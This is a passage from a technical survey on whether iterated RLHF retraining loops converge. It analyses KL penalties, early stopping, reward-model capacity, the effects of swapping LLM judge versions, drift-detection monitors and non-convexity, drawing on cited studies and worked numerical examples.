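When B, Δ, β and γ all equal 1, the bound guarantees ρ < 1 only if τ is above 1. At τ = 0.0001, it allows an ε of up to 10,000. The actual response may be far smaller, but the bound can't show that.

### Jumps without a penalty

In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu (2025) analyses the map from rewards to optimal policies when there is no penalty. The best achievable score changes smoothly. If every reward changes by at most δ, the expected total score of each action under optimal play changes by at most δ/(1 − κ), where κ is the discount factor. The optimal policy need not change smoothly, because it depends on which action has the highest score.

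When two actions tie for the best score, an arbitrarily small increase in the reward for one of them makes it the only optimal choice. Xu also covers a policy that chooses at random among k tied actions. This policy moves by (k − 1)/k in total variation when the tie breaks, which is 0.5 for two actions and 0.875 for eight.

The unpenalised policy doesn't change when each score changes by at most δ if the best answer leads every other answer by more than 2δ. But a language model has a great many possible answers, so the lead may be small. If 1,000 answers have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, neighbouring scores are about 0.001 apart, and changing each score by slightly more than 0.0005 can produce a different winner. Xu notes that rewards of 0 or 1 make exact ties common, since every correct answer gets the same reward.

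Adding a bonus for randomness to the objective removes the jumps. Xu proves that the policy's choice in any state then moves by at most δ/(2τ(1 − κ)), where τ is the weight of the bonus. For a single decision, κ is 0 and the bound equals the one for the KL penalty. In a sequence of decisions, each with its own reward, small changes accumulate, and at κ = 0.9 the bound is ten times as large.

Xu also reports an experiment in which a 72-billion-parameter model was trained with three reward models at once, one each for safety, human values and general requests. Two runs used identical data and differed only by a slight modification to the safety reward model, yet the resulting policies scored differently on a range of safety and values benchmarks. The paper doesn't give the size of the modification. It also doesn't compare two runs with identical rewards, so ordinary variation between runs could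 explain part of the difference. Xu acknowledges elsewhere that noise in training causes such variation.

Economists and computer scientists met the same problem earlier when modelling people who adapt to a classifier. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) examines the usual assumption that each person knows the rule and responds to it perfectly. Under this assumption, people move exactly to the threshold if reaching it is worth the effort, and otherwise stay put.

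One of their examples shows how this breaks the Lipschitz condition. People's features x are spread evenly between 0 and 1, passing is worth 1, and moving from x to y costs |x² − y²|. With a threshold of 1, passing costs no one more than 1, so everyone can pass without a loss. With a threshold of 1.01, passing costs more than 1 for anyone below 0.142, so about 14% of people return to their original positions. With a threshold of 1.0001, about 1.4% do. The fraction that returns is 14 times the change in the threshold in the first case and 141 times in the second, and the ratio grows without limit as the change shrinks.

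Retraining can also have no stable point when people respond perfectly to the decision rule. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove, for a one-dimensional threshold rule, that if any fraction of people never adapts, retraining alternates between two thresholds. They show that locally stable points exist if each person instead responds to a slightly wrong version of the rule. Their evidence for this assumption includes the distribution of credit scores, which has no visible jump at a common lending cut-off.

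These results depend on the hard threshold. Jagadeesan and colleagues note that the discontinuity doesn't arise in regression, where the reward varies continuously. This helps explain why *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) can call strategic classification the standard example of a Lipschitz response and warn that thresholds commonly produce discontinuous ones.

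An unpenalised policy resembles a person who responds perfectly, and the KL penalty resembles the person's error. Sampling from the KL-penalised policy is exactly equivalent to adding independent Gumbel noise with scale τ to each answer's value of r(y) + τ log π_ref(y) and picking the answer with the highest total.

### Stopping before the optimum

Actual training rarely reaches the optimum that these calculations assume. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that common algorithms only approximate the KL-penalised objective. Wolf and colleagues use one of them, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which clips its updates and is meant to limit their size by doing so (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). Training also ends after a fixed number of steps, and a policy that stops early can't have jumped to the far side of a tie.

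A policy with two possible answers shows the effect. Let z be the log-odds of the first answer, p its probability and g its lead in score, with no KL penalty. Gradient ascent on the expected score raises z at the rate g·p(1 − p). Let t be the number of steps times the step size. For small steps, solving the equation gives

2z + 2 sinh z = 2z₀ + 2 sinh z₀ + g·t,

where z₀ is the starting value. Differentiating shows that p changes by t·(p(1 − p))² per unit of g, which is at most t/16. The KL-penalised optimum changes by at most 1/(4τ) per unit of g. Stopping at time t therefore limits the response as much as a penalty of τ = 4/t would.

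With 100 steps of size 0.1, t is 10 and the equivalent penalty is 0.4. If the policy starts with a 50% chance of giving the first answer, and that answer's reward is higher by 0.1, the chance ends at 56%. If retraining reverses the lead, it ends at 44%. Without a penalty, a fully optimised policy would go from 100% to 0%. With ten times as many steps, the policy's response to a change in reward can be ten times as steep.

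The limit is weaker for a neural network, because a difference between two runs can itself grow during training. Suppose each step can enlarge an existing difference by 0.1%. Over 6,000 steps, the final difference can reach about 67 times what it would be if the differences introduced at each step simply added up. The limit is still finite, so an argument that the best policy has no finite sensitivity doesn't apply to a policy trained for 6,000 steps. But a finite limit doesn't establish that ε is small.

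Early stopping preserves the theorem's assumptions only if each round starts from the same policy. If training continues from the previous round's policy, the new policy depends on every earlier reward model as well as the current one, so the distribution map is no longer a fixed function of φ.

### When a strong response does no harm

The contraction condition allows for the reward model to change whenever the data shift, but whether the model does change depends on how well it can represent the labeller's preferences.

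Let x be the length of an answer, measured in standard deviations from the reference policy's average. Under the reference policy, x is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The labeller gives each answer a score of −0.05(x − 1)², which is highest for answers one standard deviation longer than average. The reward model can only fit a straight line, φx plus a constant.

If the policy's answers have average length a, the least-squares line through the labeller's scores has slope φ = 0.1(1 − a). Optimising against this line with a KL penalty gives a new bell curve with average length φ/τ. Each round therefore replaces a with

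(0.1/τ)(1 − a).

At τ = 0.2, the average length runs 0, 0.5, 0.25, 0.375 and approaches 1/3. At τ = 0.05, it runs 0, 2, −2, 6, −10, with widening swings around a stable point at 2/3. The policy overshoots because the line fitted to short answers keeps rising with length, and the line fitted to long answers keeps falling.

Pooling the data from all rounds prevents this. At τ = 0.05, the average length is then 0, 2, 0, 0.35, 0.47, and so on, approaching 2/3. This happens because the reward model is still trained on the early rounds, which showed that short answers were too short.

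Giving the reward model a squared term helps even more, because it can then match the labeller's scores exactly at every length. Any sufficiently varied sample of answers produces the same reward model, so the loop settles after one round, even at τ = 0.0001, where the policy reaches an average length of 0.999. The policy is still extremely sensitive to φ, but retraining no longer changes φ.

Real reward models fall somewhere between these cases. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assume that no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces human preferences exactly, so the best fit depends on which answers the policy writes. They retrain the reward model after every k policy updates, using the original preference data and no new labels. They weight each pair of answers by how much more likely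 the current policy is to write both than the policy that wrote the data. If each answer in a pair has become ten times likelier, the pair counts 100 times as much. Their error bound is proportional to the largest weight, so it weakens quickly as the current policy moves away from the original one.

In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) simulated a policy whose true quality had a single peak, with a small neural network as the reward model. Under ordinary retraining, the policy first moved towards the peak and then drifted away from it. This was particularly likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true quality, and larger reward models could improve the outcome substantially. The paper's theory assumes a strongly convex loss for the reward model.

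They also propose a correction that reduces the reward for answers the reward model overrates, in proportion to how much retraining would lower their scores. With Llama-3.2-1B as the policy and another copy of it as the labeller, they ran 500 iterations and compared the results on 817 questions. The corrected policy won 440 comparisons and lost 256 when the correction used the labeller's preferences directly. It won 242 and lost 201 when the correction used only changes between successive reward models. These comparisons measure answer quality and don't show whether either loop settled.

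*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) proves that, for squared loss, suitably normalised or regularised retraining can converge to a part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model, even if the model's own influence is much larger. A labeller with fixed preferences is a plausible source of this stable part, although the theorem doesn't cover a policy optimised against a Bradley–Terry reward model.

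### Four iterations of retraining

Wolf and colleagues ran the loop with a 410-million-parameter Pythia language model as the policy and reward models of 70 million or 160 million parameters. A fixed reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled the preferences in place of people, so they could measure the policy's true score at any point. In each iteration, the policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset, and the researchers then trained it against the new reward model for 6,000 steps of PPO. They ran four iterations, with eight random seeds for every configuration except one, which had four.

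The configurations differed in how they combined preference data, how they combined reward models, and where each round of policy training started. The gap between the reward model's scores and the true scores narrowed over the iterations. For most methods, gains shrank after about three iterations, and every configuration still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth.

Training the reward model on all the preference data collected so far worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Using only the latest data, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds, also improved on the first iteration. Beyond a divergence of about 200, the first iteration's true score fell below zero, but the iterated methods that restarted the policy stayed above it. Averaging several small reward models gave no clear advantage over using the latest one, but averaging larger ones came close to the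 results of training on all the data.

Restarting the policy from the reference model at each iteration was the most robust choice. When training continued from the previous policy, the average true score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth iteration. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's outputs. Starting from a mixture of old and new weights gave steady gains on average, but the seeds that had overoptimised badly didn't recover.

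These results show that retraining can improve a policy despite a weak KL penalty, and none of them has the runaway swings of the length example at τ = 0.05. They are much weaker evidence of convergence, because the theorem concerns the distance between successive reward models, but Wolf and colleagues report scores. A policy's score can stay steady while the policy alternates between two equally good styles.

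Pooling data across rounds is enough to make later rounds look more settled. In round k, new data make up 1/k of the total, so the pooled data can shift by at most 1/k in total variation, or 25% in the fourth round. These shifts would shrink even if retraining on the latest data alone never converged.

The configuration closest to the theorem, which restarts the policy each time and uses only the latest data and reward model, is also the one with only four seeds. In its final iteration, the distribution of the reward model's scores stayed close to that of the true scores, as one would expect near a stable point. But two models can have the same distribution of scores and still rank individual answers differently.

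Kehrenberg and colleagues describe the usual practical test for convergence, which is to stop when the model's weights change by less than a set threshold. That test works poorly here because each reward model starts with a randomly initialised output layer, so two models can assign similar scores with different weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) instead measures changes in the model's predictions. For a reward model, one would score the same set of answers with each round's model and track how the differences between the answers' scores change. Two reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds would give a baseline. If the models from successive rounds differ by no more than those two do, the loop has settled to within the noise of training.

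## Replacing one judge version with another

A settled loop can start moving again when the judge's provider releases a new version. The swap breaks the assumption that the distribution map stays the same over time, because the same policy now gets different scores. It doesn't break the Lipschitz condition, which compares two policies that face the same judge.

Suppose a judge's average score for the policy θ is 0.5 + 0.1θ, and its successor's is 0.3 + 0.1θ. Both averages have a slope of 0.1, so the two versions are equally sensitive to the policy. But the policy θ = 0.4 scores 0.54 before the swap and 0.34 after.

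An unnoticed swap can also ruin a measurement of ε. If the old version scores the policy at parameter value 0.400, the new version scores it at 0.401, and the average scores differ by 0.2, the estimated slope is 0.2/0.001 = 200.

### Three ways a new version can differ

Zhang and Yang describe each version of a judge with one formula. The judge rates an output on several criteria, such as soundness and novelty, and combines the ratings z₁, z₂, … into a score:

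score = g(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b).

The weights w set how much each criterion counts, b is an offset, and g is an increasing function. A new version can change any of these, and each change affects a policy in training differently.

**Shifted origin.** If only b changes, the new judge is stricter or more lenient but ranks outputs in the same order. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't affect training, but if g is curved, a change in b changes the scores by different amounts. For example, if g(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), two answers with totals of 0 and 1 get scores of 0.50 and 0.73. If the new b adds 2 to both totals, the scores become 0.88 and 0.95, and the gap shrinks from 0.23 to 0.07. With a KL penalty of τ = 0.1 and a reference model that gives each answer half the time, the optimal policy then gives the better answer 67% of the time instead of 91%.

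Recalibration can repair this. The developer has both versions score the same outputs, then fits an increasing function that converts new scores into old ones. Without recalibration, a shift in the scale's origin also changes how many outputs pass a fixed threshold, which could trigger a rubric rewrite under the 80% rule discussed earlier.

A new judge version can rank answers in a different order from the old one. Suppose the old version weights soundness at 0.7 and novelty at 0.3, the new version reverses these weights, and g leaves the total unchanged. The new version gives 0.6 to an answer rated 0.6 on both criteria and to one rated 0.25 for soundness and 0.75 for novelty. The old version gave these answers 0.6 and 0.4, so no function of the new score can recover the old scores. Zhang and Yang prove that whenever the new weights are not a multiple of the old ones, and outputs vary enough,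 the two versions rank some pairs of outputs in opposite orders.

The policy then learns to prefer different answers. If one answer is rated 0.9 for soundness and 0.4 for novelty, and another is rated 0.5 and 0.9, the old version scores them 0.75 and 0.62, and the new version scores them 0.55 and 0.78. At τ = 0.1, the optimal policy's probability of giving the first answer drops from 79% to 9%.

If g becomes almost flat, most outputs get the same score, and recalibration cannot separate them. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) tracks this problem during training by the share of groups whose outputs all receive the same reward and so contribute nothing to the policy update. If a judge gives 93% of outputs the same score, and scores are independent, all eight outputs in a group get that score with probability 0.93⁸, or 56%. In another 34% of groups, exactly one output has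 a different score. Normalisation magnifies even a tiny difference, so that one score determines the update from the group.

### Evidence from three pairs of open models

The 93% figure comes from one of three swaps that Zhang and Yang tested. They collected 348 research proposals based on machine-learning conference submissions, and had an old and a new version of each judge score them with the same prompt. They fixed the model weights for each version and preregistered their main analyses. They set aside 48 proposals as anchors, a reference set that includes 12 sound and 12 flawed proposals.

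The results below come from the other proposals, 220 for Qwen and Gemma and 300 for Mistral. The rank correlation is Kendall's, which is 1 if both versions rank the proposals in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

| Swap | Change in average score, in standard deviations | Rank correlation between versions | Share of top 30% replaced | Pairs the new version ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
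| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 0.61 | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.11 stricter | 0.51 | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 0.18 | 59% | 86% |

Replacing one Qwen version with another mostly shifted scores by a constant amount. A linear recalibration fitted to 40 or more proposals typically removed about 80% of the average gap between the versions' scores, but less than 8% of the variation in that gap across proposals. Much of that variation is probably noise, because two separate measurements of the same proposal's gap correlated at only 0.25.

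For Gemma, the same check gave 0.81, so its gaps are real features of the proposals. Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on the proposals that human reviewers rated lowest, and 0.43 more lenient on those they rated highest. Every recalibration that Zhang and Yang fitted to the anchors predicted Gemma 4's scores worse than Gemma 3's raw scores did, which is evidence against the explanation that Gemma 4 only stretched the scale without changing the order.

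A changed ranking can be an improvement. Of the six judges, Gemma 4 agreed best with the reviewers' ratings of soundness, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the others. A policy trained against Gemma 4 would move towards different and quite possibly better outputs, but the convergence theorems don't distinguish improvements from other changes.

Mistral-Small 3.2's scores distinguished less between proposals, although it still wrote a specific justification for each one. When asked only to list defects, it found more in flawed proposals than in sound ones. The problem depended on the prompt and the task. Rewording the rubric restored part of the spread in scores, and on code reviews the most common score made up only 31% of all scores.

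Mistral's turnover was 59%, whereas a new top 30% chosen at random would replace 70% of the old one. Because 86% of pairs were tied, the tie-breaking rule decided much of the selection. Mistral-Small 3.1's scores were also noisy, and 38% of its top set changed when it scored the proposals a second time. In a separate analysis that allowed for such noise, changing the version added 12 to 35 percentage points of turnover across the three version pairs.

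Zhang and Yang also tested whether the gap arose because the newer versions knew more. They gave both versions the same background facts about each proposal, and the results rule out a reduction in the gap of more than 0.14 standard deviations.

They recommend checking a new version on the anchors, with about 200 calls, before using it:

- If more than half the scores fall on one value, or the scores barely separate sound from flawed proposals, don't use the new version.
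- If the two versions agree on rankings less than each agrees with itself, rescore everything or keep the old version.
- If they disagree on more than 10% of pass-or-fail decisions but the rankings hold, recalibrate.

They settled the thresholds after seeing the first results, so they tested the thresholds on two further swaps. On the anchors, GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was 0.42 more lenient than V4 Flash. The check's result was to recalibrate both times. When the GPT versions scored the 220 other proposals, the change was of the same type as on the anchors but larger. The gap was 0.73 standard deviations, and pass-or-fail disagreement was 33%, compared with 12.5% on the anchors. Recalibration reduced the disagreement to 19%.

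### Evidence from hosted judges and from training

Many developers access their judge through a provider's interface and can't keep its weights fixed. After registering the hypotheses, Sunkavalli (2026, *LLM Judges as Raters*) had 12 hosted models each score the same 977 Portuguese practice essays three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000.

All five version changes shifted the average score by more than chance would explain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the essays 45 points higher than Sonnet 4, and Sonnet 4.6 scored them 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.6 scored them 19 points lower than Opus 4.5. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored them 71 points lower than Llama 3.3. The differences may come partly from how the platform serves the models.

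The correlation with human scores may not show such a shift. It was 0.51 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.53 for Sonnet 4.6, despite the drop of 133 points. Sunkavalli had predicted that a stricter measure of agreement, which penalises constant offsets, would also stay the same, but it clearly changed in four of the five cases.

Calibrating each version on 100 human-scored essays removed the false 133-point decline on average, with a standard deviation of 6.6 points between calibrations. The judges were still inaccurate on individual essays. Across the panel, subtracting each judge's average offset lowered the typical error only from 191 points to 160.

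During the study, the provider also withdrew access to Sonnet 4. A developer who intended to keep that judge frozen would have had to replace it.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compares the accuracy of Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and of four successive releases of MiniMax M2, on four datasets. Only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters gave a reliable gain, on two of the datasets. On one of these, a set of adversarial comparisons, accuracy rose from 46% to 62%. None of the nine tests between neighbouring MiniMax releases found a significant difference.

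Two judges with similar accuracy can still give different verdicts. If each is wrong on 15% of items, they can disagree on up to 30% of them. The test that Yang and colleagues used only checks whether one judge is right in more of these disagreements than the other. For a policy trained on the verdicts, every changed verdict would be a changed reward.

A swap can also be almost harmless. *Firefly* (2026) trained a policy to call software tools, using a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters both to judge the policy's work and to simulate the tools. It then re-evaluated 15 checkpoints with a larger Qwen3 model in both roles, and again with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The larger Qwen3 model lowered the success rate by 0.96 percentage points on average, and success peaked at the same checkpoint with all three models. This is reassuring for using a judge to choose between checkpoints. It is weaker evidence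 about training, where the reward depends on the ranking of individual outputs, because average success rates can hide changes in that ranking.

None of these studies swapped the judge partway through training. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) comes closer, with a training condition that uses a different safety judge but the same reward formula. Comparing whole runs with different judges shows what policy each judge produces, but not how a policy trained with one judge changes when another replaces it.

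### Telling a changed judge from a changed policy

When scores fall during training, the cause could be the policy or the judge. Li's method, introduced earlier, rescores a fixed set of human-labelled items and must raise an alarm quickly without too many false alarms.

For each criterion, two imaginary gamblers each start with a stake of 1. One bets that the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels has risen, and the other bets that it has fallen. The alarm sounds when any gambler has multiplied the stake by 100. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair, and each gambler's chance of ever reaching that point is at most 1%. With five criteria there are ten gamblers, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 10%, no matter how long the monitoring lasts. Repeating an ordinary significance test on the latest data after every observation, which is a common practice, raised false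 alarms in 75% of Li's streams in which nothing had changed.

A second monitor tracks the scores on new outputs. A stricter judge lowers these scores too, so this monitor may raise an alarm first, and the drop could be mistaken for a change in the policy. Li's rule therefore attributes the change to the judge if the monitor on the fixed items raises an alarm before the second monitor does or within a set waiting period afterwards.

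In simulations with a sharply stricter judge, this rule attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs when it used 50 fixed items and rescored one for every 20 new outputs. With 200 fixed items and one rescoring for every five outputs, it never did. Li also tested a real change by giving the same model a stricter prompt. With a waiting period of 300 outputs, the rule attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on chat answers and in every run on summaries.

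On the chat data, the method raised an alarm a median of 498 outputs after the switch between Gemini models. Chen and colleagues use 512 outputs for each policy update, so the alarm would come after about one update. On summaries, the method missed the same switch in 10 of 60 runs.

### What a swap costs a loop that would otherwise settle

Suppose retraining converges to a stable point θ_old under the old judge and θ_new under the new one. Let G be one round of retraining under the new judge, and let W be the Wasserstein-1 distance between the distributions of data that θ_old produces under the old and new judges.

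The proof of Theorem 3.5 shows that if two sets of data are a distance W apart, the models that minimise the expected loss on them are at most (β/γ)W apart. On the old data the minimiser is θ_old itself, and on the new data it is G(θ_old). So the first round after the swap moves the model by at most

‖G(θ_old) − θ_old‖ ≤ (β/γ)W.

Retraining under the new judge also shrinks every distance to θ_new by the factor ρ:

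‖G(θ_old) − θ_new‖ ≤ ρ‖θ_old − θ_new‖.

The distance between the stable points is at most the sum of these two distances. Collecting terms gives

‖θ_old − θ_new‖ ≤ (β/γ) · W/(1 − ρ).

In the one-line example with ε = 0.5, the judge's preferred amount of headings is z = 0.2 + 0.5θ, and the stable point is 0.4. If a new version prefers z = 0.3 + 0.5θ, then W is 0.1 and the stable point can move by at most 0.2. It moves from 0.4 to 0.6, so the bound is exact.

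The bound depends on W only for the policy in use at the time of the swap. One can estimate W by having both versions score that policy's latest outputs. If the distance between two copies of the same text is the difference in their scores, W is at least the difference between the two versions' average scores and at most the average absolute difference between an output's two scores.

On Sunkavalli's essays, the average scores from Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 differ by 0.133 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across the five version changes, the standard deviation of the change per essay was at most 0.104. These two figures put W between 0.133 and 0.169 for the step from 4.5 to 4.6. With β = γ = 1 and ρ = 0.8, the stable point could then move by up to 0.84. Recalibrating the origin can remove the average shift, which lowers the limit on W to 0.104 and the limit on the movement to 0.52. It doesn't remove the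 variation in score changes between essays, so that variation still counts toward the bound.

Now suppose swaps keep happening, each moves the stable point by at most Δ, and the loop retrains k times between swaps. Let e be the distance to the current stable point just before a swap. The swap increases this distance to at most e + Δ, and k rounds of retraining shrink it to ρᵏ(e + Δ). In the long run, the distance before each swap is therefore at most

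Δρᵏ/(1 − ρᵏ).

With ρ = 0.8 and k = 10, this is 0.12Δ. The table shows it for other values, as a multiple of Δ.

| Contraction factor ρ | 1 round between swaps | 10 rounds | 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.12 | 0.000 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 1.5 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 9.5 | 1.5 |

A loop near the threshold of ρ = 1 recovers slowly, and its stable point can also move further because Δ contains the factor 1/(1 − ρ).

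OpenAI dated the GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 snapshots 49 days apart. At that pace, a loop that retrains weekly and adopts each new version would have k = 7. With ρ = 0.8, the distance before each swap would be at most 0.27Δ.

All of this holds only if every judge version satisfies ρ < 1. If a new judge in the one-line example prefers z = 0.2 + 1.2θ, a model that had settled at θ = 0.4 will see θ grow without limit. Checking scores on a fixed set of items cannot reveal this, because the difference is in how the judge responds to the policy.

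Developers who still have access to both versions could phase in the new one. If they shift a tenth of the scored outputs to the new judge in each of ten rounds, the bound on the stable point's movement is Δ/10 per round. With ρ = 0.8, the largest distance is then 0.45Δ instead of Δ. But recovery takes longer. The distance after the tenth round is 0.36Δ, compared with 0.11Δ ten rounds after an abrupt swap.

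*RHyVE* (2026) studies switches between reward functions written by language models, and by default it makes them abruptly. For algorithms that train a critic, a network that predicts future reward, it also describes resetting the critic at the switch or adding a term based on the old critic's predictions to the new reward. Neither alternative helps a policy that gives a single answer to each prompt and is trained by comparing a group of sampled answers to the same prompt. This training has no critic to reset, and the added term cancels out because it is the same for every answer to a prompt.

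### Theories that allow outside change

The calculation above assumes full retraining on exact data. *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift* (Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui, 2021) covers gradient steps on noisy samples when the data depend on both time and the current model. The target is the current stable point, which may move from step to step.

For a constant step size a, they bound the expected squared distance to a moving target. Up to a constant factor, the bound is

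(1 − γa)ᵗ · (initial squared distance) + aσ²/γ + (m/(γa))².

Here σ² is the variance of the gradient noise, and m² is an upper bound on the target's average squared movement per step. The first term shrinks with time, but the other two remain. Larger steps increase the noise term, and smaller steps increase the moving-target term. With γ = 1, σ = 0.3 and m = 0.01, the best step size is about 0.13, which gives a total of about 0.02. At a = 0.01, the moving-target term alone is 1.

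This conflicts with the step-size condition of stochastic approximation, which requires step sizes to shrink towards zero. Suppose the one-line example with ε = 0.5 uses a step size of 1/n at step n, and a new judge version replaces the old one at step 10,000. Closing half of the resulting gap takes another 30,000 steps, compared with 14 steps at a constant step size of 0.1. Cutler and colleagues recommend lowering the step size only until it reaches the best value for the expected drift.

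The condition on m allows rare large changes as long as the average squared movement per step is small. If each step has a 1% chance of a swap that moves the stable point by 0.2, the average squared movement is 0.0004, so m is 0.02.

Lee and Zrnic cover full retraining when a share α of the data comes from a source that doesn't respond to the model. This share weakens the feedback by reducing the contraction factor from ρ to (1 − α)ρ. In the one-line example with ε = 1.2, retraining diverges without such data. If half the data are fixed at 0.5, retraining replaces θ with 0.35 + 0.6θ and converges to 0.875. If that half then moves to 0.6, the stable point moves to 1.0.

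A reward model's training data could combine the policy's outputs with a fixed set of texts labelled by a language-model judge, which would be the outside share. If developers replace that judge and other labellers label the policy's outputs, only the outside share changes, and the theory applies directly. The theory doesn't apply directly if the same judge also labels the policy's outputs, because replacing it then changes D(θ) too.

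Lee and Zrnic measure success by regret, the total extra loss compared with always using the current stable point. For retraining, it is at most

L/(1 − ρ′) · (initial distance + total movement of the stable point),

where ρ′ is the contraction factor with the smallest outside share, and L limits how fast the loss changes with the model. With L = 1, ρ′ = 0.8, an initial distance of 1 and five changes of 0.2, the regret is at most 10. Spread over 500 rounds, that is 0.02 per round. If the stable point moved by 0.2 in every round, the limit would be about 1 per round and would never shrink.

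One simulation included loan applicants who respond to a credit-scoring model and others who don't. When the unresponsive applicants' data changed at random every round, regret was lower if their share shrank quickly. When their data stayed the same, regret was lower if their share stayed large. Data that don't respond to the policy therefore stabilise the loop only if they stay the same.

Non-stationary reinforcement learning limits the total amount of change instead. In *Natural Policy Gradient for Average Reward Non-Stationary RL*, Jali, Pathak and colleagues (2025) let both the rewards and the transitions between states change over time. Their variation budget V is the sum, over all T steps, of the largest change in any reward and a similar measure for the transitions. A judge that changes twice, with a largest score change of 0.5 each time, adds 1 to V, whether one output's score changes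 or all of them do.

Their algorithm restarts at a frequency that depends on V, each time from a policy that chooses every action equally often, so it never has to detect a change. With V = 1 and a million steps, the formula gives about 10 restarts. A second version of the algorithm doesn't need to know V in advance. For a language model, the natural equivalent is to restart from the reference model, which was also the most robust choice in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues.

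With S states and A actions, the average reward lost per step, compared with the best policy for the current judge, is at most of order

√(SA) · (V/T)^(1/6).

For 100 prompts with two possible answers each, V = 1 and a million steps, the bound is 1.4, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 1 per step, so the bound is uninformative. It falls to 0.1 only after about 8 trillion steps. A known lower bound for any algorithm, (SA)^(1/3) · (V/T)^(1/3), is about 0.06 after a million steps, so a better method or proof could close much of the gap.

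Jali and colleagues also assume that under every policy, the influence of the starting state fades at a steady rate. This holds automatically when prompts arrive at random and each gets a single answer. Their rewards change over time but don't depend on the policy, so the result covers a judge that stays fixed between replacements, but not one that adapts to the policy.

| Result | Limit on the size of changes | Limit on their frequency | Can the judge also respond to the policy? |
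|---|---|---|---|
| Bound for repeated swaps | Each moves the stable point by at most Δ | At least k rounds apart | Yes, if ρ < 1 for every version |
| Cutler and colleagues | Average squared movement per step at most m² | None beyond that average | Yes, if the response is weak enough |
| Lee and Zrnic | Total movement of the stable point must grow more slowly than training time | None beyond that total | Yes, but this response can't change over time |
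| Jali and colleagues | Largest score changes, summed over training, must grow more slowly than training time | None beyond that sum | No |

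## Whether neural-network training meets the convexity condition

The bound on how far a judge swap can move a stable point and the contraction factor ρ both divide by γ, the least curvature of the loss. For a neural network, γ is zero or negative, so neither the bound nor the contraction result holds for its weights. The convexity condition fails even when a frozen judge scores every output perfectly.

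Curvature is more than a convenience for the proof, since the earlier example with a linear loss alternated forever at any positive sensitivity.

### Different weights, same model

Even a model with two weights can have a non-convex loss. Suppose the model outputs the product ab of its weights a and b, and its loss is ½(ab − 1)². The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give a loss of 0, but their midpoint, (0, 0), gives a loss of ½. A convex loss would be at most 0 there, because its value at a midpoint is never higher than the average of its values at the two ends.

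Larger networks have the same property. Exchanging two hidden units, along with their connections, changes the weights but leaves every output unchanged. A layer with ten units has 3,628,800 such orderings, all with the same loss, whereas a strongly convex loss has exactly one minimum. The argument uses only the structure of the network, so it applies to both a policy and a reward model. Because of this symmetry, training twice on the same data can end at different weights, so "the model that retraining produces" isn't well defined.

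The condition fails even near a single minimum. In the two-weight model, (1.1, 1/1.1) has the same loss as (1, 1), so the loss is flat along that direction and γ is 0.

L2 regularisation adds a penalty on large weights, here (μ/2)(a² + b²), which makes the curvature at the minimum 2μ. If the target responds to the model, so that it is 0.5 + 0.5ab instead of 1, each round of retraining halves the remaining distance between the output and its stable value, which is close to 1. At μ = 0.001, γ is 0.002 and εβ is about 1 in terms of the weights, so ρ is about 500. The theorem therefore does not guarantee convergence, even though the loop converges quickly.

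With the target fixed at 1, a stronger penalty doesn't make the loss convex everywhere. At a = b = s, the loss curves downwards in one direction whenever s² is greater than 1 + μ. Once μ reaches 1, the best weights are both 0, so the model learns nothing.

### The expected score as a function of logits

Reinforcement learning has a further problem, which remains even without a network. A tabular policy has one adjustable logit for each possible output, and nothing is shared between outputs. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, point out that the usual objective, expected score minus a KL penalty, is non-concave even for such a policy. (Training maximises this objective, so the condition that corresponds to a convex loss is a concave objective.)

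Suppose one answer scores 1 and the other 0, and the policy gives the better answer with probability σ(z), where z is the difference between the logits. The expected score is 0.02 at z = −4 and 0.5 at z = 0, which average 0.26, but it is only 0.12 at the midpoint, z = −2. The expected score is therefore not concave in z, so the loss, which is its negative, is not convex. This remains true with a KL penalty of τ = 0.1 towards a policy that gives each answer half the time, since the two ends then average 0.23 and the value at the midpoint is 0.09.

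If p is the probability of the better answer, the second derivative of the same penalised objective with respect to p is −τ/(p(1 − p)), which is at most −4τ. The objective is therefore strongly concave in p, although it is non-concave in the logit that controls p. This is why the earlier bound of δ/(2τ) on the optimal policy's response does not depend on the shape of the objective in the weights.

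### Penalties on distributions, and what features do to them

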